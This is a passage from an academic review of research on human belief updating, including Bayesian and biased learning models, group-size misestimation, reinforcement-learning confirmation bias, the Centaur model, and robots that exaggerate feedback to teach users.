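The researchers ran an experiment with 117 farmers. For one group, they sorted the pods a farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. For the other group, they tried a wider range of weights. Switching from the average size to the best one would raise the median farmer's expected earnings by about 7 per cent in the first group and about 38 per cent in the second. These estimates assume that prices and other practices stay the same, and they are somewhat too high because the best size was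 picked after the results were in. By contrast, 80 per cent of the farmers who tested the distance between pods did best at 15 centimetres, which most of them already used. The farmers had thus learned more about distance, which they paid attention to, than about size, which they ignored.

The farmers saw or helped with the weighing at the trials. In a survey after the next planting, the researchers could not detect any more change in their methods than in a control group's. A member of the research team then gave each farmer a simple table showing the returns from different sizes on his own plot and talked him through it. Two months later, this had raised the share of farmers who said they had changed a technique by 16 percentage points; the share in the control group was about 11 per cent. Their measured pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the control group's.

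The evidence for this last step is modest. Pods had shrunk in both groups since the first survey, and the table's effect was only a smaller decline. The 7-gram difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and it lost that significance in a stricter analysis (p = 0.14). The evidence was clearer for the change from before the table to after it (p = 0.003 and 0.015). Farmers whose results favoured larger pods also seem to have begun enlarging them before they saw the table, so they may have learned something from the trial itself.

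Some farmers may simply have followed advice, but only about 10 per cent had said beforehand that they would change their methods because an official or charity recommended it. About 40 per cent had said they would change them because of results from other plots.

In the model Hanna and colleagues use, a farmer can be a good Bayesian and still overlook the importance of pod size. Paying attention takes effort, so a farmer who thinks pod size is unlikely to matter has reason not to track it. He then remembers his harvests but not the pod sizes that produced them, so his experience can't correct his belief. The loss can be far greater than the effort he saved.

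Unlike the farmers, people in the laboratory task with the harmful bees stayed wrong because they never saw the outcomes of the choices they avoided. The farmers had outcomes for many pod sizes, so more data of the same kind would not have helped them. The study shows that they left useful information unused, as pilots did in the tunnel-in-the-sky experiments. Because the researchers never varied how many things a farmer had to keep track of, the study does not establish that overload was the cause.

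### Misjudged group sizes

People also misjudge facts that anyone can look up. In two polls by the survey company YouGov, Americans guessed what percentage of adults belong to each of 43 groups. The average guess was 21 per cent for transgender people (the true figure was 0.6), 30 per cent for gays and lesbians (3) and 29 per cent for bisexuals (4). A YouGov experiment with 3,906 Americans in 2025 found a similar pattern. People also tend to underestimate the size of large groups.

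Many commentators blame prejudice or misleading news coverage for such errors. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute them to uncertainty. Someone with only a vague impression of a group's size adjusts it towards the size they would expect a group to have. A simple way to write this is

log odds of the answer = w × log odds of the true share + (1 − w) × log odds of the expected share

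The less certain a person is, the smaller the weight w. If w is 0.27 and the expected share is 50 per cent, people would estimate true shares of 0.6, 3 and 4 per cent as 20, 28 and 30 per cent, close to the poll averages. They would estimate a group that makes up 90 per cent of the population at 64 per cent. Two adjustable numbers can easily match three averages, so this illustrates the account but doesn't test it.

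The formula has the same structure as Augenblick and colleagues' rule for misjudged signal strength, and the same Bayesian defence applies. The best evidence that the error is general comes from topics that arouse no prejudice. In *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels*, Weisberg discusses earlier work by three of the same researchers, in which people misjudged the proportions of letters in text in the same way. Under their model, there was no sign of errors specific to particular social groups.

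This makes the answers reasonable only if the expected share is itself reasonable. Someone who knew nothing about a group could sensibly expect a share near 50 per cent, but most people know that transgender people are a small minority, and a Bayesian would use that knowledge to start from a much lower figure.

The answers may not be beliefs at all. Navarro (2025) argues this about the 21 per cent figure in particular in *Some notes on probability judgement*. The average may also not describe any individual respondent, as in the bag experiments. It would be 21 per cent if 60 per cent of respondents said 1 per cent and the rest said 51 per cent.

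Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, accept that uncertainty plays a part but think that minorities also stand out in perception and memory. In their earlier experiments with colleagues, participants saw displays of Black and White faces and estimated the proportions. When 45 per cent of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50 per cent. Adjusting towards an expected share of 50 per cent or less can't produce an estimate that high. Participants also overestimated a 25 per cent minority more when it was Black than when it was White.

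Researchers dispute the explanation of the second result. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) point out in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that observers also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones, and that the claim of an extra social effect rested on a single experiment. Kardosh and Sklar now cite a replication. The estimates above 50 per cent are harder to explain by uncertainty, but they concern faces that people had just seen. A survey respondent has to judge a whole country from scattered memories, which leaves much more room for uncertainty.

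A survey by Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) partly fits both accounts. Americans became more likely to overestimate the share of people of colour as the question moved from their neighbourhood to their city, their state and the nation. This would be expected if people rely on prior expectations where they know least. People of colour were also more likely to overestimate their own group's share, which uncertainty alone does not obviously explain.

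The errors may matter even if they come partly from how people use percentages. In another face experiment, participants who learned the minority's true share supported diversity policies more than those who relied on their own impressions.

### Too much movement from too little reaction

Much of this field evidence seems to contradict the bag experiments, in which people mostly changed their beliefs too little. Overall, the geopolitical forecasts, people's predictions of their own wages and the beliefs implied by options prices moved too much.

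The difference is probably due in part to the strength of the evidence. A chip from a 70:30 bag is strong evidence, while a day's news is weak evidence about where the stock market will stand in three months, and people overreacted to weak evidence in the laboratory too. The type of question also matters. Economic forecasters predict a future number, and overreaction became the more common error when Fan and colleagues asked for forecasts instead of judgements about hidden causes.

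The remaining conflict may come from the movement test, because beliefs can move too much for their uncertainty even when every reaction is too small. Suppose the bags are split 70:30, and a person who is correctly 80 per cent sure that a bag is mostly red sees one chip from it. Under Bayes' rule, the person's belief should rise to 90 per cent if the chip is red and fall to 63 per cent if it is blue. With the average weights from the bag experiments that asked for a new answer after every draw (a = 0.53 and b = 0.88), it rises only to 84 per cent or falls only to 68 per cent.

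| | After a red chip | After a blue chip | Expected movement | Expected fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 90% | 63% | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Laboratory weights | 84% | 68% | 0.006 | −0.005 |

This person reacts too weakly to both chips. But the slight neglect of the prior pulls the belief back towards 50 per cent, so uncertainty rises on average and the test shows excess movement. The geopolitical forecasters' 20 per cent excess could therefore mean that they overreacted to the news, or that they underreacted to it while neglecting some of what they already knew. A researcher would need to know how strong the news was to tell which, but the movement test was designed for cases where that strength is unknown.

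## Fitting the same data with other models

Even in a laboratory, where researchers control the evidence, they need a model to infer from people's choices how they learned. A bias in the results can therefore come from the model rather than the people.

### Learning more from good news

Many studies report that people learn more from outcomes that favour their own choice. In the experiments in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017), 40 people chose repeatedly between two symbols and had to learn how often each one brought a reward. Half saw only the outcome of the symbol they chose, while the other half also saw what the unchosen symbol would have brought. In some blocks, both symbols brought a reward half the time. In others, one did so 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In still others, the better symbol became the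 worse one after 12 trials.

The researchers fitted the usual prediction-error formula, but with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. People who saw only their own outcomes had a higher rate for better-than-expected outcomes (p = 0.03). People who saw both outcomes showed the same pattern for the symbol they chose, but they learned more about the rejected symbol when it did worse than expected. A model with two rates, one for outcomes that confirmed the choice and one for outcomes that contradicted it, described this second group best. Palminteri and his co-authors called the pattern a confirmation bias.

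Such a bias can create a preference between equally good symbols. Suppose the learning rate is 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.1 for disconfirming ones, and a person keeps choosing one of two symbols that each give a reward half the time. The person's estimate of the chance of reward drifts towards 75 per cent for the chosen symbol and 25 per cent for the other. Participants with larger fitted biases developed stronger preferences between equally good symbols.

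### The same bias in an unbiased learner

Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality*, simulated a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly and fitted the same kind of model to its choices. If the learner starts out considering every reward probability equally likely, its learning rate is

learning rate = 1 ÷ (number of outcomes already seen + 3)

The learning rate falls from 1/3 for the first outcome to 1/26 for the twenty-fourth, as Bayesian rates do in any stable world, and at each step it is the same for good and bad news. Yet the fitted model had a higher learning rate for good news than for bad about the chosen option, and the reverse for the other option.

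The explanation is how often a learner switches. Suppose symbol A has won 12 times out of 20 and symbol B 8 times, and three learners all estimate A's chance of winning at 59 per cent and B's at 41 per cent. Then A loses and B wins.

| Learner | New estimate for A | New estimate for B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, rate now 1/23 | 57% | 43% | A |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 41% | 59% | B |
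| Constant rates of 0.3 (confirming) and 0.1 (disconfirming) | 53% | 47% | A |

The Bayesian learner stays with A because 20 earlier outcomes outweigh one new one, whereas the biased learner stays because it discounts the bad outcome. A model whose learning rates cannot fall can reproduce the Bayesian learner's steady choices only with unequal rates, so the fitting procedure makes them unequal.

Godara also worked out how the estimates move apart when both symbols are equally good. If each pays off with probability p, his equations imply that

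next average squared gap = (1 − rate)² × current average squared gap + 2 × p × (1 − p) × rate²

The first term shrinks the gap and the second adds new chance differences. For a Bayesian learner and symbols that pay off half the time, the typical gap is 0.25 after two outcomes and still 0.13 after 24, when another outcome moves an estimate by only about 0.02. Early luck therefore makes the learner favour one symbol, and the falling learning rate preserves that preference for a long time. A confirmation bias also reduces switching, but by widening the gap.

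Godara scored each model on the human data by how badly it fitted, plus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The Bayesian model had the best (lowest) average score, at 22.1, compared with 23.3 for the confirmation-bias model and 24.6 for an unbiased model with a constant learning rate. Its lead over the confirmation-bias model comes entirely from the penalty. The confirmation-bias model fitted the choices 5.2 points better, but its penalty was 6.4 points larger because it has two extra parameters. Godara does not conclude that people are Bayesian, and suggests that a mixture of bias and falling learning rates may describe them better.

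Cecchi and Palminteri (2025) responded by reanalyzing six datasets in *Genuine Learning Biases Persist After Accounting for Temporally Decreasing Learning Rates*. Models with a learning bias did better than both the Bayesian model and models with falling learning rates, and the bias remained in models that allowed for both a bias and falling rates.

In *Reply to Cecchi and Palminteri*, Godara (2026) objects that the two applied a model meant for a stable world to blocks in which the better symbol changed, where it was bound to fail. He adds that they tested only one way learning rates might fall, although people's rates can rise again after a change. He also objects that they fitted one set of parameters to all of a person's blocks, whereas he had fitted each block separately.

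The last difference affects the penalty for each fitted parameter. With four blocks of 24 choices, a parameter fitted separately to each block adds 12.7 points to the total penalty, while one fitted once to all 96 choices adds only 4.6. Separate fitting therefore favours the Bayesian model, which has the fewest parameters. Godara defends separate fitting by showing that a person's fitted rates in one kind of block are almost uncorrelated with their rates in another (the correlations lie between −0.01 and 0.13). But if the rates are so unstable, 24 choices are too few to establish a person's bias or its absence, which weakens both sides' arguments.

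*Learning From Success or Failure*, an earlier study of a gambling task, also did not clearly favour either model. The bias towards good news disappeared once the model's learning rates could change over time, but the model with constant rates fit 55 participants better and the model with changing rates fit 54 better.

Godara proposes an experiment to distinguish between the models. After people have learned about two symbols, the experimenter trains them separately on a third, then has them choose between it and one of the old ones. Suppose the favourite old symbol pays off 50 per cent of the time, but a biased learner values it as if it paid off 75 per cent of the time. If the new symbol pays off 60 per cent of the time, an unbiased learner should prefer it and the biased learner should not. The test works only if the separate training does not inflate the new symbol's value in the same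 way.

### Repeating a choice out of habit

People may also repeat a choice because they made it before, regardless of the outcome. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, added this habit to the model and refitted Palminteri's data. The bias towards good news nearly disappeared among people who saw only their own outcomes (p = 0.88). Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, then reanalysed nine experiments with 363 participants. Accounting for habit made the bias significantly smaller, but it remained in most experiments and overall.

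Habit and bias can still be mistaken for each other when a model includes both. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated learners with no bias and with habits as strong as those of real participants. When they fitted the combined model to these learners, part of the habit showed up as a learning bias in nearly every experiment. The error shrinks with more data, but in one typical design it took about 7,000 trials to disappear, and most of these experiments have a few hundred. A common fitting method made the error larger by assuming in advance that habits are weak.

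To measure how much false bias to expect, they fitted each participant's choices with a model that has a habit but no bias, simulated 1,001 sets of choices from it, and fitted the combined model to those. A real bias should exceed the false bias in the simulations. The fitted bias did so in five of the ten experiments when they measured it as the difference between the two rates, and in four when they divided that difference by the sum of the rates. Across all ten experiments together, the bias was larger than habit could explain (p < 0.001).

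This is the best evidence so far that some of the bias is real. But the simulated learners all had constant learning rates, and Vidal-Perez and colleagues mention that falling rates could also cause repeated choices, so their test does not rule out Godara's objection.

The new task they propose might answer this question. People learn about four options, two with a high average payoff and two with a low one. In each pair, one option's payoffs vary more than the other's. Participants first choose between good and bad options, seeing both outcomes each time. They later choose between the two good options and between the two bad ones, without seeing outcomes. Someone with a confirmation bias will overrate the more variable good option, because its best results count too much, and underrate the more variable bad option, because its worst results count too much. A taste for risk would favour the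 more variable option in both pairs. Habit should produce no preference, and neither should falling learning rates, as long as they are the same for good and bad news.

Even a real confirmation bias need not be harmful. Several simulation studies have found that biased learners earn more than unbiased ones. Godara points out that these unbiased learners had constant learning rates, so they kept abandoning good options after a little bad luck. A bias may therefore be a crude substitute for a falling learning rate. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) compare the benefits of bias and habit, and cite a meta-analysis that detected both in human learning.

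### Noise in the reasoning

All these models attribute whatever they cannot explain to noise, usually in the final choice. *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) investigates where the noise arises. Participants saw between 2 and 16 tilted patterns, at about three per second, and said which of two or three "decks" the patterns came from. Each deck favoured a different tilt, but the decks' ranges of tilts overlapped widely. The best strategy is to work out how strongly each pattern supports each deck, add up the support and choose the deck with the highest total.

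Noise could enter when people see a tilt, when they weigh and add the evidence, or when they choose. Noise in choosing affects each decision once, however long the sequence, while the other two kinds enter with every pattern and build up. The excess variability in people's choices grew steadily with the number of patterns, which rules out choosing as the main source of the noise.

Poor eyesight was not the main source of the excess variability either. To explain the choices by vision alone, the researchers had to assume that people could barely distinguish tilts 19 degrees apart with two decks and 23 degrees apart with three, even though the patterns were of the same kind. In a second experiment, a tone on half the trials told participants to judge only the last pattern, and on these trials their threshold for distinguishing tilts was 2.4 degrees. When the researchers fitted all three sources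 together, inference accounted for 89 per cent of the excess variability in the first experiment and 96 per cent in the second. Vision accounted for 6 and 1 per cent, and choosing for about 5 and 3 per cent.

"Inference" here includes systematic errors as well as random ones. The visual-search experiment with tilted ellipses could not separate the two, but Drugowitsch and colleagues did so in a third experiment by secretly showing every sequence twice. A systematic error leads a person to give the same wrong answer both times, whereas random errors often lead to different answers. Systematic errors, such as giving too much weight to the latest patterns, accounted for about a third of the shortfall from ideal performance. Almost all of the rest came from random error in the inference, through which people lost nearly 30 per cent of the information in each pattern.

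The method treats anything that changes between the two showings as random, so someone who alternates between two simple, systematic rules would look noisy. But the size of the error stayed about the same from the first half of the experiment to the second, so slow changes of strategy are an unlikely explanation.

Random errors can also look like underreaction. In the problem with two bags of chips, the correct odds are about 30 to 1. Suppose half of the participants give odds seven times too high and the rest give odds seven times too low. The errors cancel on the log-odds scale, but as probabilities the answers are 99.5 and 81 per cent, which average 90 instead of 97, because there is more room for error below 97 than above it. But if the errors followed a bell curve on the log-odds scale, the median answer would still be 97 per cent, so noise of this kind can't explain why the median answer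 to Kahneman and Tversky's very similar problem was only 70 per cent.

### Judging from a few mental samples

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, offer a reason why even the median might move towards the middle. They suppose that people judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases. To estimate the chance of knocking down a coconut at a fair, you might picture several throws and count the hits. If you picture one throw and it hits, the proportion of hits is 100 per cent, but it would be foolish to conclude that you can't miss. A Bayesian would combine the sample with a prior about how large probabilities tend to be:

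estimate = (imagined hits + β) ÷ (imagined throws + 2β)

The number β describes the prior. At β = 1 every probability is equally likely beforehand, and the estimate after one hit is 2/3. If N is the number of imagined cases, the average estimate is

average estimate = [N ÷ (N + 2β)] × probability + β ÷ (N + 2β)

The table shows the result for β = 1. "Probability" here means the share of hits in an unlimited number of imagined throws. This share may differ from the truth.

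| Probability | 2 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 17% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 83% | 88% |
| 99% | 75% | 91% | 97% |

People's estimates tend to be too high for rare events and too low for common ones. Zhu and colleagues object to calling this a bias, because someone with only a few samples will be more accurate on average if they move their estimates towards the middle, provided the prior is roughly right. But this adjustment makes the person's probabilities inconsistent. After one throw that hits the coconut and knocks it off, the person gives a probability of 2/3 to a hit, 2/3 to a hit that knocks it off, and 1/3 to a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

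Costello and Watts (2018), in *Probability Theory Plus Noise*, describe a reasoner who has no prior and makes random mistakes instead. This person also counts cases in memory, but miscounts each one with probability d, taking a hit for a miss or a miss for a hit:

average estimate = (1 − 2d) × probability + d

This is the same straight line. For example, ten samples with β = 1 give exactly the same averages as miscounting one case in twelve. Average estimates of single events therefore can't show whether a person is correcting sensibly for a small sample or making mistakes.

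Both accounts also explain why some combinations of people's judgements obey probability theory when the separate judgements do not. The probability of A plus the probability of B, minus the probability of both and minus the probability of at least one, should be zero. Two terms are added and two are subtracted, so equal pulls towards the middle cancel. In experiments, this total is close to zero on average, but the totals for combinations with unequal numbers of added and subtracted terms are not.

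Costello and Watts apply their model to the bags of chips too. They assume that people imagine drawing samples from each bag and sometimes miscount the chips. If people miscount one chip in ten, the answer to the problem of eight red and four blue chips falls from 97 to about 93 per cent. It would fall to 75 only if they miscounted a third of all chips, so miscounting probably isn't the whole explanation.

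The two accounts make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy if it is frosty. Suppose 10 per cent of days are icy, 10 per cent are frosty and 8 per cent are both, so the correct answer is 80 per cent. In the account based on random errors, an error rate of one in ten means that half of the days a person counts as frosty had no frost, and the average answer falls to 43 per cent. In the Bayesian sampler, people imagine only frosty days, and an equally strong pull towards 50 per cent gives an average answer of 74 per cent.

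Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students for such judgements about the English weather. For each of two pairs of closely related descriptions, such as "icy" and "frosty", they calculated four combinations of answers that should average zero if Costello and Watts are right. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The sampler also best described the average answers of 40 participants, and the noise model those of 18. In another experiment, with 84 students and less closely related events, the key combinations were close to zero and did not distinguish between the models, though the sampler still fitted more people's averages.

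The evidence is less clear for the spread of each person's answers. The sampler fitted better when the researchers assumed that people imagine no more than about 17 cases, but when they allowed larger samples, the noise model fitted about as well in the first experiment and better in the second. People also round their answers, which may affect the two models differently.

Neither pull towards the middle appears in every task. In one experiment that Costello and Watts discuss, people watched coloured circles come out of a box and repeatedly estimated the share of one colour, which occasionally changed without warning. The median estimates followed the true share with no systematic bias. Costello and Watts explain this by a second effect of noise. When people check whether recent circles fit their current estimate, miscounting pushes the estimate towards the extremes and cancels the pull towards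 the middle.

### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

A sceptic might say that the Bayesian sampler makes an error look like good reasoning by adding a convenient prior. Bowers and Davis (2012) criticised Bayesian psychology as a whole for such "just-so stories", arguing that researchers can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the assumed penalties for errors until almost any behaviour looks optimal, and that the resulting models rarely predict behaviour better than simpler ones.

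A Bayesian model that fits the same data is easy to construct. A person who answers 75 per cent in the problem with two bags may be a perfect Bayesian who distrusts the experimenter. If that person thinks there is a 46 per cent chance that the chips came from an evenly mixed bag, 75 per cent is the right answer. Other degrees of suspicion would justify any other answer between 50 and 97 per cent.

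Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied the same year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the purpose of these models. The four said they were not claiming that people are optimal. They used Bayes' rule as a framework for building models, and argued that a framework should be judged by whether it leads to useful discoveries, while each model should be tested against the data. To dispute this, Bowers and Davis's rejoinder quoted Norris's 2006 statement that the behaviour of his model of reading followed "entirely from the assumption" that readers approximate optimal Bayesian decision makers.

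Each side is right about part of the literature. A framework does not have to be falsifiable, but a researcher who says that a particular error is really good inference is making a claim about particular people, which needs its own evidence. Rahnev and Denison describe the same dispute in research on perception, where defenders of optimality complain that critics single out a few papers. In response, Rahnev and Denison reviewed the wider literature and found eight classes of suboptimal decisions.

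The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the opposite complaint, accusing behavioural economists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic errors where there are none. One of his examples is the belief that a coin is less likely to produce three heads in a row than two heads followed by a tail. For exactly three tosses this is wrong, since both have a probability of 1/8. But over four tosses, three heads in a row appears in 3 of the 16 possible sequences, while two heads followed by a tail appears in 4. Someone who has watched short sequences of tosses would be right to expect the second pattern more often.

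Gigerenzer also warns against mistaking random error for bias. Suppose half of all events have a 40 per cent chance of happening and the other half a 60 per cent chance. A forecaster's estimates are equally likely to be 20 points too low, correct or 20 points too high. Of the events she rates at 80 per cent, only 60 per cent happen, so she appears overconfident. But her average estimate for events with a 60 per cent chance is 60 per cent. The apparent bias comes from grouping the events by her estimates instead of by their true chances.

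Better tests can settle some of these disputes. For example, if all twelve chips were red, a suspicious Bayesian with the same 46 per cent suspicion should answer about 98 per cent, because an evenly mixed bag would hardly ever produce such a sample. A researcher can therefore test this explanation by estimating the suspicion from one sample, keeping it fixed, and checking whether it predicts people's answers to other samples.

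Measuring the prior independently also helps. Zhu and colleagues estimated one from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and what probabilities people attach to them. The best value of β was 0.27, which means that people talk mostly about probabilities near 0 and 1. With this prior, the pull in the middle column of the table would require only about three imagined cases instead of ten. The sampler then predicts how many cases people imagine, which researchers could test, for instance by giving people less time. They could also check whether a prior predicts answers in other tasks, as Stocker and Simoncelli suggested for the slow-motion prior.

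### Models that learn the rule from data

Researchers can also train a neural network on people's choices to find out how they learn, without choosing between a Bayesian and a biased model in advance. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar did this in a 2025 *Nature* paper with recurrent networks, which carry information from one trial to the next. Their networks had only one to four units, while such networks often have dozens or hundreds. Across six reward-learning tasks with humans and animals, these small networks often predicted an individual's choices better than the standard models, including Bayesian ones, and as well as much larger networks.

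The networks are small enough for researchers to plot what each one has learned. With one unit, they can plot how far each outcome shifts a preference against how strong the preference already was. If a learner has a constant learning rate, plotting the change in its estimate after a win against the estimate gives a straight line. A rate that depends on the current estimate bends the line, and habit shifts it. Researchers can therefore look for a bias without building it into the model. But the network's units are still open to interpretation, and a good fit does not establish that people compute in the same way.

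Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues took the opposite approach with Centaur, also published in *Nature* in 2025. They started with Meta's large language model Llama and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. They then tested how well Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on. The typical probability it assigned to the option a person chose was about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. Centaur beat those models in almost every experiment, and it still predicted well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

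Critics doubt that Centaur reveals much about human thought. Jeffrey Bowers, who co-wrote the critique of Bayesian models, and his colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people recall about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of some tasks with an instruction to always pick the same answer. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It may therefore rely partly on statistical patterns in the transcripts, such as a tendency to repeat answers, rather than on understanding the task.

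Neither criticism changes how accurately Centaur predicted the experiments it was tested on, and accurate predictions can expose gaps in a simpler model. In a task where people compared two products using expert ratings, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a hand-built model did not. The hand-built model assumed that people either counted the favourable ratings or followed the most reliable expert. In the choices it missed, people seemed to do some of both, and a revised model that blended the two rules predicted about as well as Centaur.

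## Robots and other machines that predict what a person will learn

Models such as Centaur predict what people will choose, but a machine that teaches also has to predict how an observation will change a person's internal model in order to work out which observation to provide. For example, if a robot arm lags behind its operator's gestures, the robot could exaggerate the lag so that the operator notices it sooner.

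How much the robot should exaggerate depends on how the operator learns. Suppose the true lag is 10, the operator expects no lag, and the robot is meant to make the operator's estimate correct after one observation. The table compares a Bayesian learner whose learning rate starts at 0.8 with a gradient learner whose rate is fixed at 0.3.

| Lag shown | Bayesian learner's new estimate | Gradient learner's new estimate |
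|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| 33.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 |

If the robot mistakes the Bayesian learner for a gradient learner, it shows a lag of 33.3 and leaves the operator's estimate further from the truth than before the lesson. Mistaking a gradient learner for a Bayesian one does little harm, but the lesson is hardly better than showing the true lag. Both calculations assume that the operator believes the lag shown is the true one. An operator who suspects exaggeration will discount it.

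### Altering what people see

In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) built software that changes a display to correct the user's beliefs. The software makes its own estimate of the situation, such as where a car is on a track. It then uses a model of how the user interprets the display to pick the image that should bring the user's belief closest to that estimate.

When the user's bias is unknown, the software estimates it from their behaviour. After each round the user says what they were trying to do, so the software can calculate what a near-perfect player would have done in any situation. It then looks for the misreading of the display that would make the user's actions make the most sense.

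Twelve people each performed four tasks.

| Task | Difficulty for the user | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | Saw one row of pixels at a time | Showed the most informative rows first | 74.2% correct, against 71.7% with rows in random order (p < 0.01) |
| Driving in a video game | Video froze repeatedly | Replaced old images with predictions of the current one | Higher scores (p < 0.001) |
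| Finding a goal on a grid | A third of the landmarks were missing from the map | Mentioned landmarks that were on the map and stood in only one place | Reached the goal sooner (p < 0.01) |
| Landing a spacecraft in a video game | Tended to land at an unsafe angle | Exaggerated the tilt indicator | Smaller average tilt (p < 0.05) |

The experimenters imposed the difficulty in the first three tasks, so the results show that software can work around a restriction, but not that people naturally have one. Even an ideal observer would struggle to recognise a digit from a few rows of pixels. Reddy and colleagues cite Mulder's thesis for the difficulty of following many instruments at once, but none of their tasks gave people too much to look at.

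The driving task comes closest to a natural failure in this group. People could tell that the video had frozen, yet they steered as though the image were current. A good Bayesian would have estimated how far the car had moved since the freeze began. But each freeze lasted only about a quarter of a second, so people had little time to adjust.

Only the landing task involved a bias that people already had. Reddy and colleagues suspected that players underestimated small tilts and therefore corrected them too late. They modelled the perceived tilt as an S-shaped function of the displayed tilt, with two adjustable numbers. With one possible setting of these numbers, a player perceives a tilt of 10 degrees as about 8, so the software has to display about 13 degrees for the player to perceive 10. The fitted curves differed between players, but the software generally exaggerated the tilt.

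Tian and colleagues base their claim that people systematically over- or underestimate on this indirect evidence. Nobody asked the players how far they thought the craft was tilting. The software modeled them as acting almost optimally on whatever tilt they perceived, so it would also have counted slow reactions or timid use of the thrusters as misperception. An exaggerated indicator would help a slow or timid player too. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether more accurate beliefs caused the improvement.

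Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, because everyone played without help first. The same problem affects the grid task, where the software needed data from earlier rounds before it could help. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance improved sharply when the assistance began, whereas practice would probably have improved it gradually. The landing task concerns how people perceive a tilt at one moment, not how they revise a belief as evidence accumulates.

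### A robot arm that exaggerates its faults

Tian and colleagues wanted to predict how such beliefs develop. They treat the learner as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes over time according to a rule:

next internal model = f(initial internal model, everything the person has seen and done so far)

The internal model might be a person's estimate of how strongly a robot responds to commands. Tian and colleagues fit a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, rather than choosing a rule f in advance. Since nobody can observe an internal model, the researchers look for the rule under which people's actions make the most sense given what they would have believed at each moment. To keep the calculation manageable, they approximate the robot's physics with linear equations and the person's goals with quadratic ones.

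The robot then uses the fitted rule to plan its teaching. It executes the average of its own command and the person's, and it tries to keep the sum of two penalties low:

penalty = (person's internal model − truth)² + (executed command − person's command)²

Intervening is worthwhile as long as the person's internal model is badly wrong. As the model improves, the second penalty gives the robot a reason to leave the person in control.

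Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated gradient, Bayesian and threshold learners. A threshold learner follows the gradient only when it is steep enough. When they simulated teaching the gradient and threshold learners, teaching based on the fitted rule worked about as well as teaching based on the true rule, and both led to faster learning than random interventions or none.

The threshold learner is the hardest to finish teaching. A simplified version has a learning rate of 0.3 and ignores any error smaller than 3. If the true lag is 10 and the learner starts at 0, its estimate rises to 3.0, 5.1, 6.6 and 7.6, then stops because the remaining error is only 2.4. Showing the true lag again would not help, but a single exaggerated lag of 15.6 would bring the estimate to 10. In the simulated robot-arm task, the robot kept intervening with the threshold learner but withdrew once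 the gradient learner had understood the arm.

Tian and colleagues chose these learners, so the simulations are not evidence that people learn in any of the three ways. They then tested people, who steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. Participants had to guide the arm's tip to four points in a diamond pattern while the software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people provided data for fitting the learning rule, and another ten took part in the test. Each of the ten used the arm both with and without teaching, with a different direction of drift each time. When teaching, the robot at first exaggerated the drift.

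With teaching, people's commands were closer to the best possible ones (F(1,19) = 12.9, p = 0.001). But participants did not feel they had performed better (p = 0.689) or understood the arm better (p = 0.299). Tian and colleagues suggest that runs of about a minute were too short for people to notice a difference. People may also have adapted without realizing it, as they did in the reaching experiments.

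The test's only comparison was between teaching and no teaching, so it does not show that the fitted learning rule caused the improvement. A robot that exaggerated every drift by a fixed amount might have done as well. The evidence that the effect of teaching changed between the first and second halves of a session was also weak (p = 0.098). The researchers measured people's commands while the robot was still intervening, so the study does not show how well people would have controlled the arm afterwards.

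The training data also did not match the lesson. The twelve people who provided the data had learned without assistance, so the data covered how people respond to the arm's ordinary drift but not to an exaggerated one. In the simulations, by contrast, Tian and colleagues had randomised the robot's interventions to cover a wider range of experience. They did not report whether the rule fitted to people resembled a gradient, threshold or Bayesian learner. The experiment is encouraging evidence that robots can teach by exaggerating, but it provides almost no information about how people depart from Bayes' rule.

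### The cost of a wrong model

The systems built by Reddy, Tian and their colleagues both infer people's beliefs by assuming that people act sensibly on them. Many other systems assume that people's beliefs are correct and infer their goals instead. For example, if a player misjudges gravity and crashes a spacecraft well short of the landing pad, a system that assumes the player understands gravity will infer that the player was aiming for the crash site.

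In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how large such errors can become. In the worst case, for any task with continuous actions and any set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes but have a true goal so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half its largest possible value.

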